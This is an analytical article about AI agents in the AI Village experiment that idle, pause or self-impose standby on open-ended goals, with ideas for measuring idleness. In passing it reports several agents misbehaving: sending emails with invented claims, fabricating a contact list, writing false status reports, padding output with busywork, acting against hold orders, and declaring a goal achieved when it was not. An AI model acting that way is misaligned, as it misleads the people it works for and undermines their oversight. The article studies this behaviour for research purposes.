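# Idling and waiting for instructions in AI agents with open-ended, multi-day goals

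## How an agent is kept running for days

An AI agent is a language model that software calls repeatedly and equips with tools, so that it can take many steps without a person prompting each one. Many agents get jobs with a clear end, such as fixing a bug. An open-ended goal specifies a direction or a result, such as raising money for charity, but neither the steps nor the point at which to stop. Given days or months to pursue such a goal, some agents keep finding things to do. Others idle, meaning that they take no step that could advance the goal, although such a step is available and permitted. Idle agents sleep, announce that they are standing by, or wait for instructions that nobody plans to send. The main record of this behaviour is the AI Village, a public experiment that the charity AI Digest has run since April 2025. Its agents run on models from several developers, and each has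 its own computer and access to a shared group chat.

Two agents that joined the Village a day apart in July 2026 show how widely agents' activity can range. GPT-5.6 Terra, which runs on an OpenAI model, had the goal of maximizing views on a YouTube channel. According to AI Digest's profile page, *GPT-5.6 Terra*, it published a short video on its first day but only three in about four months. By November it had written notes telling itself to stay on "trigger-only standby", with no ordinary publishing, promotion or research unless a qualifying event occurred. (GPT-5.6 Luna, a sibling model, also waited for weeks, according to AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Luna*.) Grok 4.5, which runs on an xAI model, had the goal of maximizing views on a website of Village news. According to AI Digest's *Grok 4.5*, it put up a site within two minutes of receiving the goal, published 13 articles by that evening and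 later passed 3,000. The site collected no visitor figures, so the article count is evidence of activity but not of views.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the narrative on these profile pages, which comes with a warning about inaccuracies. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, the documentation for the project's public data, advises researchers to treat AI-written summaries as secondary because the summarizing model cannot see inside the agents' computer sessions. The evidence for Terra is better because its profile reproduces Terra's own notes, which match the narrative.

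Both agents ran on nearly the same harness, the software that builds a model's prompt, carries out its actions and calls it again. The harness makes it possible for an agent to wait for weeks, but it can't by itself explain why one agent published and the other waited.

### One pass through the loop

Binksmith describes the cycle in *How the AI Village works*, AI Digest's own FAQ from mid-2026. The harness first assembles a prompt, which opens with standing text written by the staff, called the system prompt. This text describes the agent's situation and tools and reminds it of the current goal. If the agent also has a personal goal, that appears below the Village-wide one. The agent's memory notes, which it has written for itself, come next. The prompt ends with new group chat messages and the agent's own latest actions, along with the thoughts that accompanied them.

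The model picks a tool from the menu by replying in a set format. It might type text, click at certain coordinates, run a command or send a message to the chat. The Village server carries out the instruction, takes a screenshot, and sends it to the model in a new prompt. The model then picks another action, and the cycle repeats for as long as the Village is open.

The agent takes one action on each pass. Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, describes this turn-by-turn loop in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Gemini agents kept trying to click and type in the same response, so they get an extra written reminder never to do so. A small job like posting a video therefore takes many separate choices, and the agent could do something else at each one.

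### What carries over from one hour to the next

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and hours of clicks and screenshots would overflow it. After every 40 actions, the harness encourages the agent to use a "consolidate" tool. The agent is prompted to write down whatever it wants to remember, the harness adds the new entry to the end of its existing notes, and a fresh session starts with those notes in view. At the 140 computer actions an hour that AI Digest logs for Terra, 40 actions take about 17 minutes. An agent that pursues one plan all day therefore restarts many times, resuming from its notes each time. Grok 4.5 numbers its consolidations, and its notes of November 5 are numbered 2498.

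Once the notes exceed a certain length, the harness prompts the agent to shorten them. The staff encourage it to keep as much as it can and reject a rewrite that is absurdly short. Whatever the agent keeps stays in its notes indefinitely, including when the Village moves to a new goal.

This works, but some information is lost. Binksmith mentions that an agent will sometimes forget it has a Twitter account and never tweet again. A search tool lets agents ask another AI about past dates, which it answers by reading the chat transcript from that period, but the agent first has to realize that something is missing. Kozobarich points to a harder problem, which is that a conclusion tends to survive compression without the doubts and reasoning behind it, so the next session takes "that issue has been resolved" as fact. Notes can also contain instructions, which the agent reads again at each later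 step. AI Digest's *GLM-5.3 Flash* shows that the notes of GLM-5.3 Flash, an agent on a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, include an instruction to repeat a certain check on every turn.

### The pause

For much of the Village's history, agents could also pause themselves for a chosen length of time. The dataset records PAUSE and WAIT as separate event types.

CrewAI's *Wait Tool*, the documentation of a similar feature in another agent framework, explains that without one, an agent that has started a long job, such as a software deployment, either checks on it over and over or gives up before it finishes. Microsoft's *Tell me when* describes a more structured version built by the company's researchers, in which the agent carries out certain actions at a set interval until some condition holds. The user sees the interval and the condition as part of a plan and can change them before anything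 runs. A Village agent that suspends itself chooses the length of the pause, and the event if it is waiting for one, without a user reviewing those choices first.

If the AI-written account in AI Digest's *Each agent* (2026) is right, the staff removed the pause tool in the week or so after October 15, 2026, but agents kept idling. According to the same account, most of the Village was posting "idle" memory notes every few minutes on November 4, and a day later Terra was still opening computer sessions with titles like "Silent trigger-only standby". An agent without a pause tool can still start a session and do nothing useful in it, or write a note saying that nothing has changed.

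Changes like this one complicate comparisons over time. AI Digest does not publish the Village's code, but it keeps a dated changelog of edits to prompts, tools and memory, and asks researchers to read it before drawing conclusions about behaviour. For instance, a drop in logged pauses after mid-October need not mean that any agent became more active.

### Goals, hours and the people in charge

A new goal usually arrives as a message in the group chat each Monday, though some goals run much longer than a week. The goal that Terra and Grok worked under began on July 6, 2026, with 22 agents and 22 personal goals. The kickoff message gave an expected length of two to five weeks, but the goal ran for four months. The agents could choose their own methods, and their instructions in the message were to be "ambitious, strategic, thoughtful, creative and relentless" for the entire period. Nothing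 in the message suggested that they wait, which matters for Terra's case.

The Village opened with four agents running for two hours each weekday. According to AI Digest's timeline, this increased to three hours on July 18, 2025, and to four on October 22. By the July 2026 kickoff it was eight hours, and a later copy of the FAQ, on the AI Village newsletter's site, gives the schedule as 9am to 5pm Pacific time. The number of agents also grew, to 27 by Kozobarich's count. "Running for days" therefore means running over a series of working days, with nights and weekends off.

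Staff seldom step in. In mid-2026, when the Village still ran 20 hours a week, Binksmith estimated that they usually sent one kickoff message and perhaps one to four steering messages. He said they step in because of technical faults, understandable confusion about the set-up, or agents drifting far from their goal, although they often let the drift continue to see where it leads. They also stop things they find unacceptable. In October 2026, for example, one of the Village's creators ordered an agent to take down merchandise that mocked a named academic. On the mid-2026 figures, an agent waiting for a person to tell it what to do next would see a steering message only once in every five to twenty hours of running time, and that message might not be addressed to it. Automated nudges, which tell an agent that it appears to be idling, have at times filled part of the gap.

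At first any viewer could write in the group chat, and people helped stuck agents get moving again, sent them on errands and occasionally trolled them. AI Digest staff give conflicting dates for when this ended. Binksmith says it lasted from April to August 2025, while Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, says it ended midway through a contest to run merchandise stores that began on June 26 and was over by mid-July. A quiet spell in those first months is hard to compare with a later one, because a viewer could interrupt it at any moment.

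Agents do have a proper reason to wait when they need approval for outreach. Before contacting real people or posting on sites meant for humans, they must submit the recipient and the text through a "request outreach approval" tool. Staff then approve or refuse the request based on whether the message would be of substantial value to the recipient. Agents don't need approval to reply to people who wrote first or to message AIs outside the Village. AI Digest introduced this rule after agents repeatedly overestimated how welcome their messages would be. Tekofsky reports that in 2025, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained invented claims about partnerships with charities or how many people had adopted their game.

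An agent that waits for staff to approve an email before sending it is not idling on that email, because it isn't yet allowed to send it. But the approval rule can excuse only a limited amount of waiting. AI Digest reports that on November 2, 2026, an email to a researcher was approved within three minutes. Refusals are also common, and they permanently rule out an approach. In either case, the agent can still improve its own website or make and submit its next video.

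### Why doing nothing is a choice here and hardly arises in a chat

In a chat with an assistant, the model runs only when the user sends a message. It can't be idle between messages because it isn't running. When it does run, it has a message to reply to, and any reply, even a refusal or a request for clarification, returns the turn to the user.

Developers train models for this format. A language model starts out as a text predictor, trained on a huge body of writing to continue whatever text it is given. It may continue a question with an answer, or with five more questions if the text looks like the start of an exam paper. Instruction tuning trains the predictor further, turning it into an assistant that answers requests. In its basic form, developers collect requests with good responses and train the model to produce similar responses. They often follow this with training on people's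 preferences between rival answers. The typical example starts with a request and ends with a finished response, so the model gets plenty of practice at doing what somebody asked and much less at deciding what to do when nobody has asked for anything.

The Village harness calls the model in a loop without waiting for a user's turn, whether or not anything has happened since the last call. An agent that asks the group chat which of two projects to take up gets its next prompt even if nobody has answered, whereas in a chat window the question would end its turn. The agent then has to choose again whether to pick a project itself, ask once more, work on something else, or let time pass. Agents also have to take a deliberate step to speak. AI Digest's *GPT-5.4* (2026) shows that GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model in the Village, keeps a note reminding itself to reply in chat only through the message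 tool and never in its normal output.

At Terra's average rate, these choices add up to about 1,100 computer actions in an eight-hour day. Waiting doesn't lower the count. Terra logged 96,768 computer actions in 690 hours in the Village, while Grok 4.5, with its thousands of articles, logged 49,241 in 670. These counts don't measure progress toward a goal. The harness kept calling Terra, and for most of four months Terra's choices amounted to standing by.

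The loop can also encourage activity instead of waiting. Kozobarich quotes Claude Opus 4.6 as saying that its set-up rewards activity and that the easiest course is to keep posting. An agent's description of its own motives is weak evidence, but it is plausible that a menu of tools and endless prompts could lead to pointless activity as easily as pointless waiting.

The Village's harness might be holding some agents back. AI Digest ran one informal check of this, on general capability rather than idling, by adding a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a different harness based on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Over four months, the staff noticed no major difference in competence between the two copies. This is some evidence that the harness wasn't limiting Opus 4.5, but little evidence about Terra. A bigger problem, which Tekofsky raises about the whole project, is that each model normally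 has a single running copy with a single history of notes, so an observer can't tell a trait of the model from a habit that this copy wrote into its memory. Terra and Grok differed in model, in notes and in the work their goals required. To find out which of these differences mattered, someone would have to start several fresh copies of Terra on the same goal and count how many stopped publishing.

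## What counts as idling and how to measure it

An agent is idling only if it is doing nothing without a good reason. An agent that is waiting for an outside event, blocked, finished, or under orders to hold looks much like an idle one from outside. An agent can also wait on one step when it could be working on another, so it's better to judge idling for particular steps than for the agent as a whole.

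### Waiting, blocked, finished and held

Whether an agent waiting for an outside event is idling depends on whether it could do anything useful in the meantime. Claude Opus 4.6 had the goal of maximizing its mana, the play money on the prediction market site Manifold. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6* shows that on November 5, 2026 it was opening sessions with titles like "Monitor markets, sleep cycles until 5 PM". Its notes tracked the average US petrol price, which was falling by about two cents a day. A trader with a bet on tomorrow's price has to wait until tomorrow. Claude could have looked for other markets to bet on while it waited, but with a balance of only 116 mana there may have been little point. This is a borderline case, and the session titles alone aren't enough to settle whether Claude was idling.

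An agent is blocked when it has tried a step and failed for reasons outside its control. Whether its waiting counts as idling depends on whether it has another route to the goal. According to AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, the agent of that name used to respond to obstacles by posting hundreds of near-identical "I will wait" messages. In one it wrote: "The only way out is to act, not talk. I will wait." Later, when its goal was to write a web serial and its command line was broken, it still had another route. It pasted chapters into the group chat, and Claude Opus 4.8 published them. Agents can also be wrong about being blocked. Tekofsky reports that in 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product in its shop because it kept misclicking. It had recorded the errors in its memory notes, so it came to expect each new misclick to be another system bug.

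An agent has finished when no further step could improve the result. Some Village goals allow this. Gemini 3 Pro emptied its inbox by archiving every email at once, and if it had then waited for new mail, it would have been finished, although archiving everything is a poor way to handle email. With a goal like "maximize views", an agent can nearly always do something more to improve the result. Tekofsky observes that agents in late 2025 often became less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks. An agent that stops at that point may look finished, but under an open-ended goal it is idling.

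An agent is held if somebody with authority has told it to stop and the order covers the step in question. GPT-5.6 Luna went from idle to held within days. Until early November, it was waiting on a condition it had set itself. Then the Village took up a new goal, a live map of the world's AI agents, with two other agents in charge. Luna's notes of November 12, which AI Digest reproduces, record that those two ordered a "room-level standstill", which barred Luna from inspecting, changing or publishing anything without an assignment that named it. AI Digest also shows that GPT-5.4 was on "silent standby" that month unless the project's lead gave it work.

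When an agent has been told to wait, acting on its own initiative is a mistake. During the same project, GPT-6 Astra, one of the agents in charge, repeatedly ordered Gemini 2.5 Pro to stop merging work that nobody had assigned to it. Gemini promised "disciplined, silent inaction" each time, and then acted on a go-ahead meant for another agent. A measure that rewarded every self-started step would rate Gemini's behavior above Luna's.

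In its last weeks, GPT-5.6 Terra was idling with respect to its YouTube goal. Its sessions had titles like "Await EgoNight correction", which sounds like waiting for an outside event, but Terra had set that condition itself and could have uploaded a video in the meantime, as it had on its first day.

### Why activity counts mislead

The obvious way to find idle agents is to count their actions. AI Digest shows running totals on each agent's profile page, and the table uses seven of these pages, including *Claude Fable 5* and *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. The last two columns come from dividing the page totals.

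| Agent | Active hours | Computer actions | Actions per hour | Actions per session | Messages per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 690 | 96,768 | 140 | 31 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 770 | 103,340 | 134 | 33 | 0.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 790 | 61,342 | 78 | 32 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 960 | 73,609 | 77 | 25 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,207 | 167,199 | 139 | 30 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,166 | 197,111 | 169 | 34 | 2.9 |
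| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2,038 | 358,414 | 176 | 35 | 21.2 |

An agent's action rate doesn't show whether it is idle or working. Terra and Luna mostly stood by, yet they logged actions at well over one and a half times the rate of Fable 5, which spent four months running a merchandise store with around fifty products, roughly 20 orders and about $360 in profit. GPT-5.4 had almost exactly Terra's rate, but over the same summer and autumn it was trying to get its art onto people's walls, and AI Digest credits it with three confirmed permanent placements.

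The reason is probably what the counter includes. The profile pages don't define a "computer action", and Binksmith uses "actions" loosely, for "clicks, messages, etc", when he explains how often agents update their notes. According to AI Digest's documentation, one table in the public dataset has a row for every turn of computer use, about 1.14 million in total, and another lists about 37,000 computer sessions. That is about 31 turns per session, and the profile counters give between 25 and 35 actions per session. The match suggests that the counter adds one for each pass through the loop, whatever the agent did on that pass. Checking that nothing had changed would then count the same as publishing a video. Anyone with access to the dataset could test this inference by counting Terra's rows.

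If it's right, actions per hour mostly reflects how fast an agent gets through its sessions, because the number of actions per session hardly varies. That speed depends partly on the model. In *The AI Village in Numbers*, Tekofsky compared how much 12 agents talked over 24 weeks and attributed the differences in messages per hour mostly to the harness and the speed of the developers' servers, rather than to the models' decisions. Fable's low actions per hour may likewise only mean that its model takes longer to reply.

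"Active hours" is also misleading. Terra's 690 hours over 89 days average 7.8 hours a day, nearly all of the Village's eight-hour day, so the figure evidently measures how long the Village was open to Terra, including time on standby.

Counting output instead of actions has the opposite weakness, because an agent can score well through busywork, which produces output without advancing the goal. Opus 4.6 once logged 28,200 sudoku "completions" in a day, and a staff member eventually told it to stop padding.

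### Messages and session titles

Message rate is an unreliable measure of idling. Terra and Luna stand out in the table's last column, with about one message every two hours, but plenty of busy agents are quiet too. The chart on AI Digest's page for Terra ranks every agent in its room by messages per hour, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are among those below Terra. A talkative agent may also be talking about waiting, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

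The rate also depends on which hours it covers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate is 21 messages an hour when calculated from its totals, 9.2 in the chart on Terra's page, and 1.6 in the chart on its own page. The charts probably cover different rooms and periods. Comparisons between agents should use figures from the same weeks.

Session titles are more useful because they can show whether an agent intended to wait or to act. An agent states a goal for each computer session, and the dataset stores it. In early November, Terra's titles were variations on "Silent trigger-only standby", while one of Fable's was "Send Nervli my repo list, maybe poem 625 Gorgon" (Nervli is an artist who follows the Village).

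A session title can show that an agent was on standby, but not why. Luna's sessions after the standstill had titles like "Await explicit Luna assignment", which would also have fit its earlier, self-imposed wait. Titles also describe what an agent planned to do, which may differ from what it did. The dataset's documentation warns that agents misreport, and advises researchers to check their statements against the screenshots. Each profile page shows only the five latest sessions, out of more than 3,000 in Terra's case, so getting more than an impression requires the full data.

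### Measures the transcripts would allow

AI Digest gives researchers access to the dataset on request, after a manual review. Besides sessions and turns, the dataset has a timeline of about 233,000 events, about 165,000 memory entries, the chat, and the goals with their start and end times. These records are enough to measure idling in at least four ways.

One measure is the share of sessions that an agent spends on standby. A researcher could take a random sample of an agent's sessions, read the title and turns of each, and label it as working, waiting, blocked, finished, held or idle. The hard part is deciding whether a useful step was available. A cautious rule would label a session idle only if the agent had taken such a step before and nothing had since prevented it from doing so again. By that rule, another upload was available to Terra. Labelling at this scale is feasible. Tekofsky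 describes a review that checked 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning for signs of deliberate deception and found 64 cases.

Session shares leave out the time an agent spends paused, because a paused agent opens no sessions. *Season recap of the village* reports that in the Village's first weeks, GPT-4o paused itself on successive days for reasons the staff couldn't work out, until they replaced it on the twelfth day. For such an agent, total time paused as a fraction of the Village's open hours is a better measure of idling than any count of sessions. Pauses that run past closing time should be counted only up to closing. The measure works only until around mid-October 2026, when staff reportedly removed the pause tool.

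A third measure is the time from kickoff to the first subgoal that an agent sets itself, meaning the first session whose goal contains something the kickoff message didn't spell out. This would identify agents that are slow to start, but it would miss agents that start quickly and then stop. Terra, for example, would score very well because it had a channel and a video up on its first day, though it stopped afterwards. The longest gap between new subgoals would therefore have to be reported as well.

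The most informative measure may be the chance that an idle session is followed by another idle session, because it separates agents that take short breaks from agents that get stuck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents A and B each run 101 sessions and each idle in 40 of the first 100.

- With A, 16 of the 40 idle sessions lead straight into another idle session, and so do 24 of the 60 working sessions. The chance of idling next is 40% either way, so it makes no difference what A has just been doing.
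- With B, 36 of the 40 idle sessions lead into another idle one, which is 90%. Only 4 of the 60 working sessions do, or about 7%. B seldom starts idling but rarely stops once it has.

Suppose an agent that has just idled has a constant chance *p* of idling again in the next session. Each idle session then has probability 1 − *p* of being the last, so an idle spell lasts 1/(1 − *p*) sessions on average. This is 1.7 sessions for A and 10 for B. At Terra's 4.5 sessions an hour, A's average spell would last about 22 minutes and B's more than two hours, although both agents idle 40% of the time. Nudging A achieves little because it would soon resume anyway, but a nudge that gets B working again might save hours.

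A high *p* can also arise because an agent's overall rate of idling changed. Suppose another agent idles at random in 10% of its sessions in July and 90% of the same number of sessions in August. Across both months, 82% of its idle sessions precede another idle one, even though no session influenced the next. Researchers should therefore calculate *p* separately for each week and each goal. Even then, *p* only describes how long idleness lasts, not why it happens. A rule in the agent's notes could produce a high value, and so could a week with a broken computer if the labels don't distinguish blocked sessions from idle ones.

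Nobody seems to have published figures like these for the Village. The posts listed in AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* include analyses of persuasion and of how Gemini 2.5 Pro's problems compounded, but none has a title about idling. The page also advertises grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for work on the data. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), which compares the Village with other long-running tests of agents, comes closest. It lists "unproductive loops" among the agents' limitations but doesn't report how common they were.

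### What the Village can't settle

The main weakness of the evidence is that it covers only one lasting copy of each model, and better measures wouldn't fix that. Terra's 3,138 sessions could give a precise estimate of how often this copy of Terra idled. But every session after the first began from notes that earlier sessions had left, so the sessions are statistically closer to one observation than to three thousand, and they would be of very little use for estimating how often a second copy would idle.

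The agents also influence each other through the shared chat. In 2025 the OpenAI agent o3 invented a contact list of 93 people, the other agents believed it, and the episode took up more than eight hours of every agent's time. Most measures would count those hours as activity. In one gaming contest, the agents copied each other's choice of game. When AI Digest reran the contest without letting them share information in the chat, each stuck with the first game it had picked. So the chat affects what an agent does next, and an agent's apparent initiative may be someone else's suggestion. Tekofsky calls the Village's events "existence proofs". They show that an agent can idle for months, but not how often a given model will.

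The AI-written profile stories are also a weak source, though comparing them with the counters can expose doubtful claims. According to Terra's story, it objected to automated messages about its idling "dozens" of times a day from mid-August. But Terra sent only 392 chat messages in its whole time in the Village, enough for about 16 days at two dozen a day. The objections may have continued for only a short time or gone somewhere the counter doesn't cover, or the claim may be exaggerated. The chat transcript is in the dataset, so this would be easy to check.

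## Agents that slept, announced they were waiting, or only monitored

Agents in the Village had idled before Terra's months on standby, but more briefly and less deliberately. Since the Village's first two weeks, some agents have slept, talked about waiting, or kept checking on things that hadn't changed. In most of these cases, neither the agent nor anyone else had planned the inactivity.

### Sleeping

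OpenAI's GPT-4o was one of the four agents in the Village when it opened in April 2025. Their goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could. About a week in, the AI Village newsletter reported that GPT-4o kept pausing itself, first for a few seconds and then for a minute. One day it paused for 12 hours as soon as the Village went live. The agents ran for about two hours a day at the time, so GPT-4o missed the whole day. The staff never worked out why, and on April 15 they replaced it with GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model.

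GPT-4o probably had not forgotten its goal. Binksmith says in Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*, a 2025 podcast interview, that the prompt contained no reminder of the goal at the time, because staff had messaged it to the agents only once, at the start. But AI Digest's *GPT-4o* reproduces the agent's last memory notes, which open with the fundraiser and its $3,500 target.

Incompetence is a better candidate. Binksmith says that GPT-4o could operate the tools but couldn't combine actions to get around a problem. According to its profile, it spent several sessions stuck on the same "Create a PIN" screen and repeatedly opened a drawing program when it was trying to open its email. Pausing may have been one of the few things it could do reliably, but that doesn't explain why the pauses got longer. One guess is that GPT-4o was continuing a pattern, as language models tend to do. An agent's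 prompt includes its own latest actions, so a few short pauses could have made another, longer one more likely. The event log could help test this by showing whether the long pauses came after runs of short ones or after failures.

GPT-4o may also have slept less than its reputation suggests. It took 1,966 computer actions in 18 active hours, or 109 an hour, and sent 12.8 chat messages an hour, slightly more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, two of its original teammates. If those hours include the time it spent paused, it must have been awake for much of that time. On April 14, the day before it left, it opened five sessions in 35 minutes to prepare for and monitor a Twitter Q&A.

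According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, its replacement, GPT-4.1, stayed awake but wrote false reports about what other agents were doing, took on tasks and then dropped them, and produced many Google Docs that nobody used. The staff eventually prompted it to go back to sleep. An idle agent was probably better for the team than one that created work for everyone else.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which joined in March 2026, once slept for even longer, but by accident. AI Digest reports that it missed a whole launch day and then explained in the chat that it had "miscalculated" its pause and woken from "a literal 24-hour sleep". Confusing minutes with hours could have caused this. Because the Village runs only during working hours, an agent that pauses for 24 hours in midweek misses one full day of working time, whenever the pause begins. The pause ended when the time ran out, and Gemini recognized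 it as a mistake, so it is weak evidence of how much initiative Gemini has.

Even a well-judged pause can come at a bad moment, because a paused agent doesn't respond to events. AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026) describes a real gathering that agents hosted in San Francisco one evening in June 2026. Half an hour before the doors opened, Claude Opus 4.8 noticed spam on a digital wall for guests' contributions. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had taken on cleaning the wall, was paused, so Gemini 3.1 Pro came from another chat room and hid the spam.

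### Waiting on a holiday

AI Digest's *Holiday* covers four days in May 2025, after the first fundraiser, when the staff let the agents do whatever they liked. The agents ran for eight hours in total. The OpenAI agent o3 immediately started a scavenger hunt for odd Wikipedia articles, but after about twelve minutes the hunt gave way to "increasingly elaborate waiting loops", according to the AI-written summary.

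It's debatable whether this counts as idling. The agents had no goal to work toward, and the staff had said the next one would begin soon, which is a fair reason to wait. But the agents also had permission to do almost anything, and they ran out of ideas within minutes.

Another proposal from o3, to write a story by taking turns adding a sentence, ended the waiting. This kept the agents busy for the rest of that day and into the next. They had reached sentence 154 when Binksmith asked what they were doing and steered them towards choosing their next goal. The format probably helped, though it also gave the agents no reason to stop. Each sentence left the next agent with an obvious thing to do, whereas someone on a scavenger hunt has to think of a new target after each find.

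Agents without a goal didn't always wait. AI Digest's timeline lists three more holidays that summer, and its short summaries describe projects instead. In June, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent three days debugging its web browser. In July, o3 ran a role-playing game about a heist. In August, the agents set up a form to collect environmental data, but spent two days failing to share a working link to it.

### Announcing the wait

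Claude Opus 4.5 arrived on November 25, 2025, in the second week of a goal to "start a Substack and join the blogosphere". Around that time, several agents stopped blogging to help o3 with a configuration file, and AI Digest says they spent days on this sort of debugging. According to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5*, the new agent started a Substack newsletter immediately, then spent most of the week announcing that it was waiting. In one message, it said that it had already announced this several times and that another message "would just be noise".

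Because the harness keeps calling the model, an agent that neither pauses nor starts some work can easily repeat itself. Opus 4.5 evidently recognized that the noise was a problem but didn't choose the action that would have stopped it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same trouble and sent hundreds of "I will wait" messages. In its summary, AI Digest counted it as a breakthrough when Gemini stayed silent for more than 175 minutes during a week in which the agents gave each other therapy.

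Opus 4.5 talked a lot about waiting, but it can't have been waiting all week. *The Best Lack All Conviction* (2025), an outside account of the same days, notes that Gemini 2.5 Pro and every Claude Opus and Sonnet model published a post on November 27. GPT-5 and o3 had published nothing since November 17, though they weren't necessarily idle, since o3 at least had its file to fix.

Some agents announced that they were about to act but did not follow through. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5 was playing a role-playing game with other agents while a separate team raised money. AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026) reports that GPT-5 said for more than eight days running that it would complete one particular step, and only then did the required files appear. Kozobarich describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 promising, during a run of short and technically broken sessions,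 that this time it would make progress, and then quitting 80 minutes early. It returned to work only after repeated automated nudges. She also observes that when one agent announces that it is wrapping up for the day, others do the same, so one announcement can lead the whole group to stop.

### A silence that became an achievement

In June 2026, Opus 4.5 went quiet, and the other agents were impressed. The goal for its chat room was "Surprise each other!" Opus 4.5 had been publishing short numbered text fragments, about 845,000 by then, and had taken on the character of a river otter from another agent's bestiary of the Village. On June 8 it added 44 more fragments, the last at 12:21 PM, and stopped. The other agents decided that the gap was intentional and compared its length with the previous record.

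Opus 4.5 treated the silence as an achievement too, writing that the otter "didn't push faster - it breathed longer". The next fragment, "The Otter Surfaces", came the following day. AI Digest's profile gives the length of the silence as 21 hours, but its summary of the goal puts the new fragment at 4:27 PM, which would make it 28 hours. The figures agree if 4:27 PM is in UTC, because the fragment would then have appeared at 9:27 AM San Francisco time, after 21 hours and 6 minutes.

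For most of that time the Village was closed for the night. The gap had reached 277 minutes by about 5 PM on the first day, and it ended on the second day, probably less than half an hour after the agents started running. Opus 4.5 therefore had about five hours in which it could have published a fragment and didn't. It may well have done other things then, since the gap is only between fragments.

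Even if it did nothing else, the case for calling this idling is weak, because the goal was to surprise the others and the silence surprised them. The Village also probably didn't need fragment 845,045 any sooner. It is more worrying that the agents so readily found a meaning for the stop after it had happened. If a group of agents treats an unexplained halt as a deliberate choice, none of them has a reason to ask what went wrong.

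### Monitoring

Monitoring is harder to recognize as passivity because the agent is visibly doing something. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) writes that GPT-5.4 invented a new type of busywork during the second charity fundraiser, in April 2026, by monitoring the Village through repeated history searches. Tekofsky jokingly compares this to refreshing a mailbox "so no one assigns you new tasks", but there is no evidence that GPT-5.4 was trying to avoid work. It may have repeated the searches simply because they were easy and always returned something to read.

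GPT-5.4 also did a lot of real work on the fundraiser. For instance, it published the campaign on YouTube, but only after a human supporter corrected its assumption that it couldn't create a channel. An agent that wrongly believes an option is unavailable will see fewer useful steps than it has, and may naturally fill the time by checking for news.

A check is more useful the more likely it is to change what the agent does next. According to AI Digest, GPT-5.4 settled into watching its forms, email and code-sharing threads in its later art project. Some of this was justified, because only a person could hang a picture and report back, and a few people did. But GPT-5.4 also sent hundreds of near-identical status updates. At the June event, DeepSeek-V3.2 posted monitoring updates roughly every two minutes, far more often than anyone needed.

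### Two fundraisers a year apart

The 2026 fundraiser, held on the Village's anniversary, was a deliberate repeat of the first, so it allows a rough comparison between older and newer agents. The staff let a small team of newer models work on it while the other agents did something else.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the goal | 38 days | 23 days |
| Running time | 66 hours | 93 hours |
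| Agents | 4 | 4, with 2 more near the end |
| Viewers could write in the group chat | Yes | No |
| Money raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Money raised per hour | About $30 | About $5.50 |

The newer agents raised about a quarter as much money, despite running for longer and producing far more. They built a 29-page campaign site, two games and two videos. Tekofsky's main explanation is that people were less excited to follow the agents, and followers had been the main source of donations in 2025. Viewers could no longer join the chat, and an AI-run fundraiser was no longer much of a novelty. The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AIs, having spent the previous week talking to agents outside the Village. On one small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. In its summary of the goal, AI Digest also reports that approvals for outreach were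 slow.

The team also had too low a target for the first half of the goal. It believed that the 2025 agents had raised $232, and had celebrated beating them, before Binksmith corrected the figure on the thirteenth day. The error might have given the agents a reason to relax, but the higher target didn't noticeably speed up donations. The agents had raised $300 by the time of the correction, or about $25 a day, and they raised another $210 over the remaining ten days, or $21 a day.

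Tekofsky doesn't list passivity among the causes, and the comparison wouldn't be a good test of it. The 2025 team did better even though one member kept falling asleep. Donations depended heavily on who was watching, so an agent could show a lot of initiative without reaching anyone who had money to give.

### What changed with newer models

Tekofsky says that GPT-5.4 no longer sleeps like GPT-4o or loops like GPT-4.1. GPT-4o's unexplained pauses, which grew from seconds to half a day, seem to have been limited to 2025. She calls OpenAI's models "the sleepers", but GPT-4.1 was too active within days of GPT-4o being too passive, so the developer alone is a weak predictor of how a model will behave.

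Agents still pause excessively. At the June event, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 received automated reprimands for pausing repeatedly while a human host was trying to run the show. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, missed its cue twice. It blamed one miss on having stopped to consolidate its memory in the middle of a demonstration, which is a problem of timing more than initiative. Its behavior in the fundraiser was less excusable: it joined for the last few days, spammed message boards for agents as its teammates had been doing, and then switched to what Tekofsky called "straight-up waiting".

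The clearest change is that waiting has become quieter and more organized. By November 2026, GPT-5.4's notes included a reminder to "avoid repetitive standby acknowledgments", and Opus 4.5's included an order from another agent to "wait quietly for direct assignment". Both had instructions to hold at the time, so the silence was appropriate. About a week earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro had chosen "terminal standby" with two days left on its goal of maximizing its followers on a social site. The staff had told it to stop contacting people, but it could still post on the site. Its notes listed the maximization as "successfully achieved" at 63 followers.

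## How waiting becomes a standing rule in an agent's memory

GPT-4o's pauses in 2025 ended when the timer ran out. A wait that lasts for weeks has to be renewed, because the harness keeps calling the agent for another action. In the Village, memory notes renew the wait. Once an agent has written that it must wait for some event, it rereads that instruction at the start of every session.

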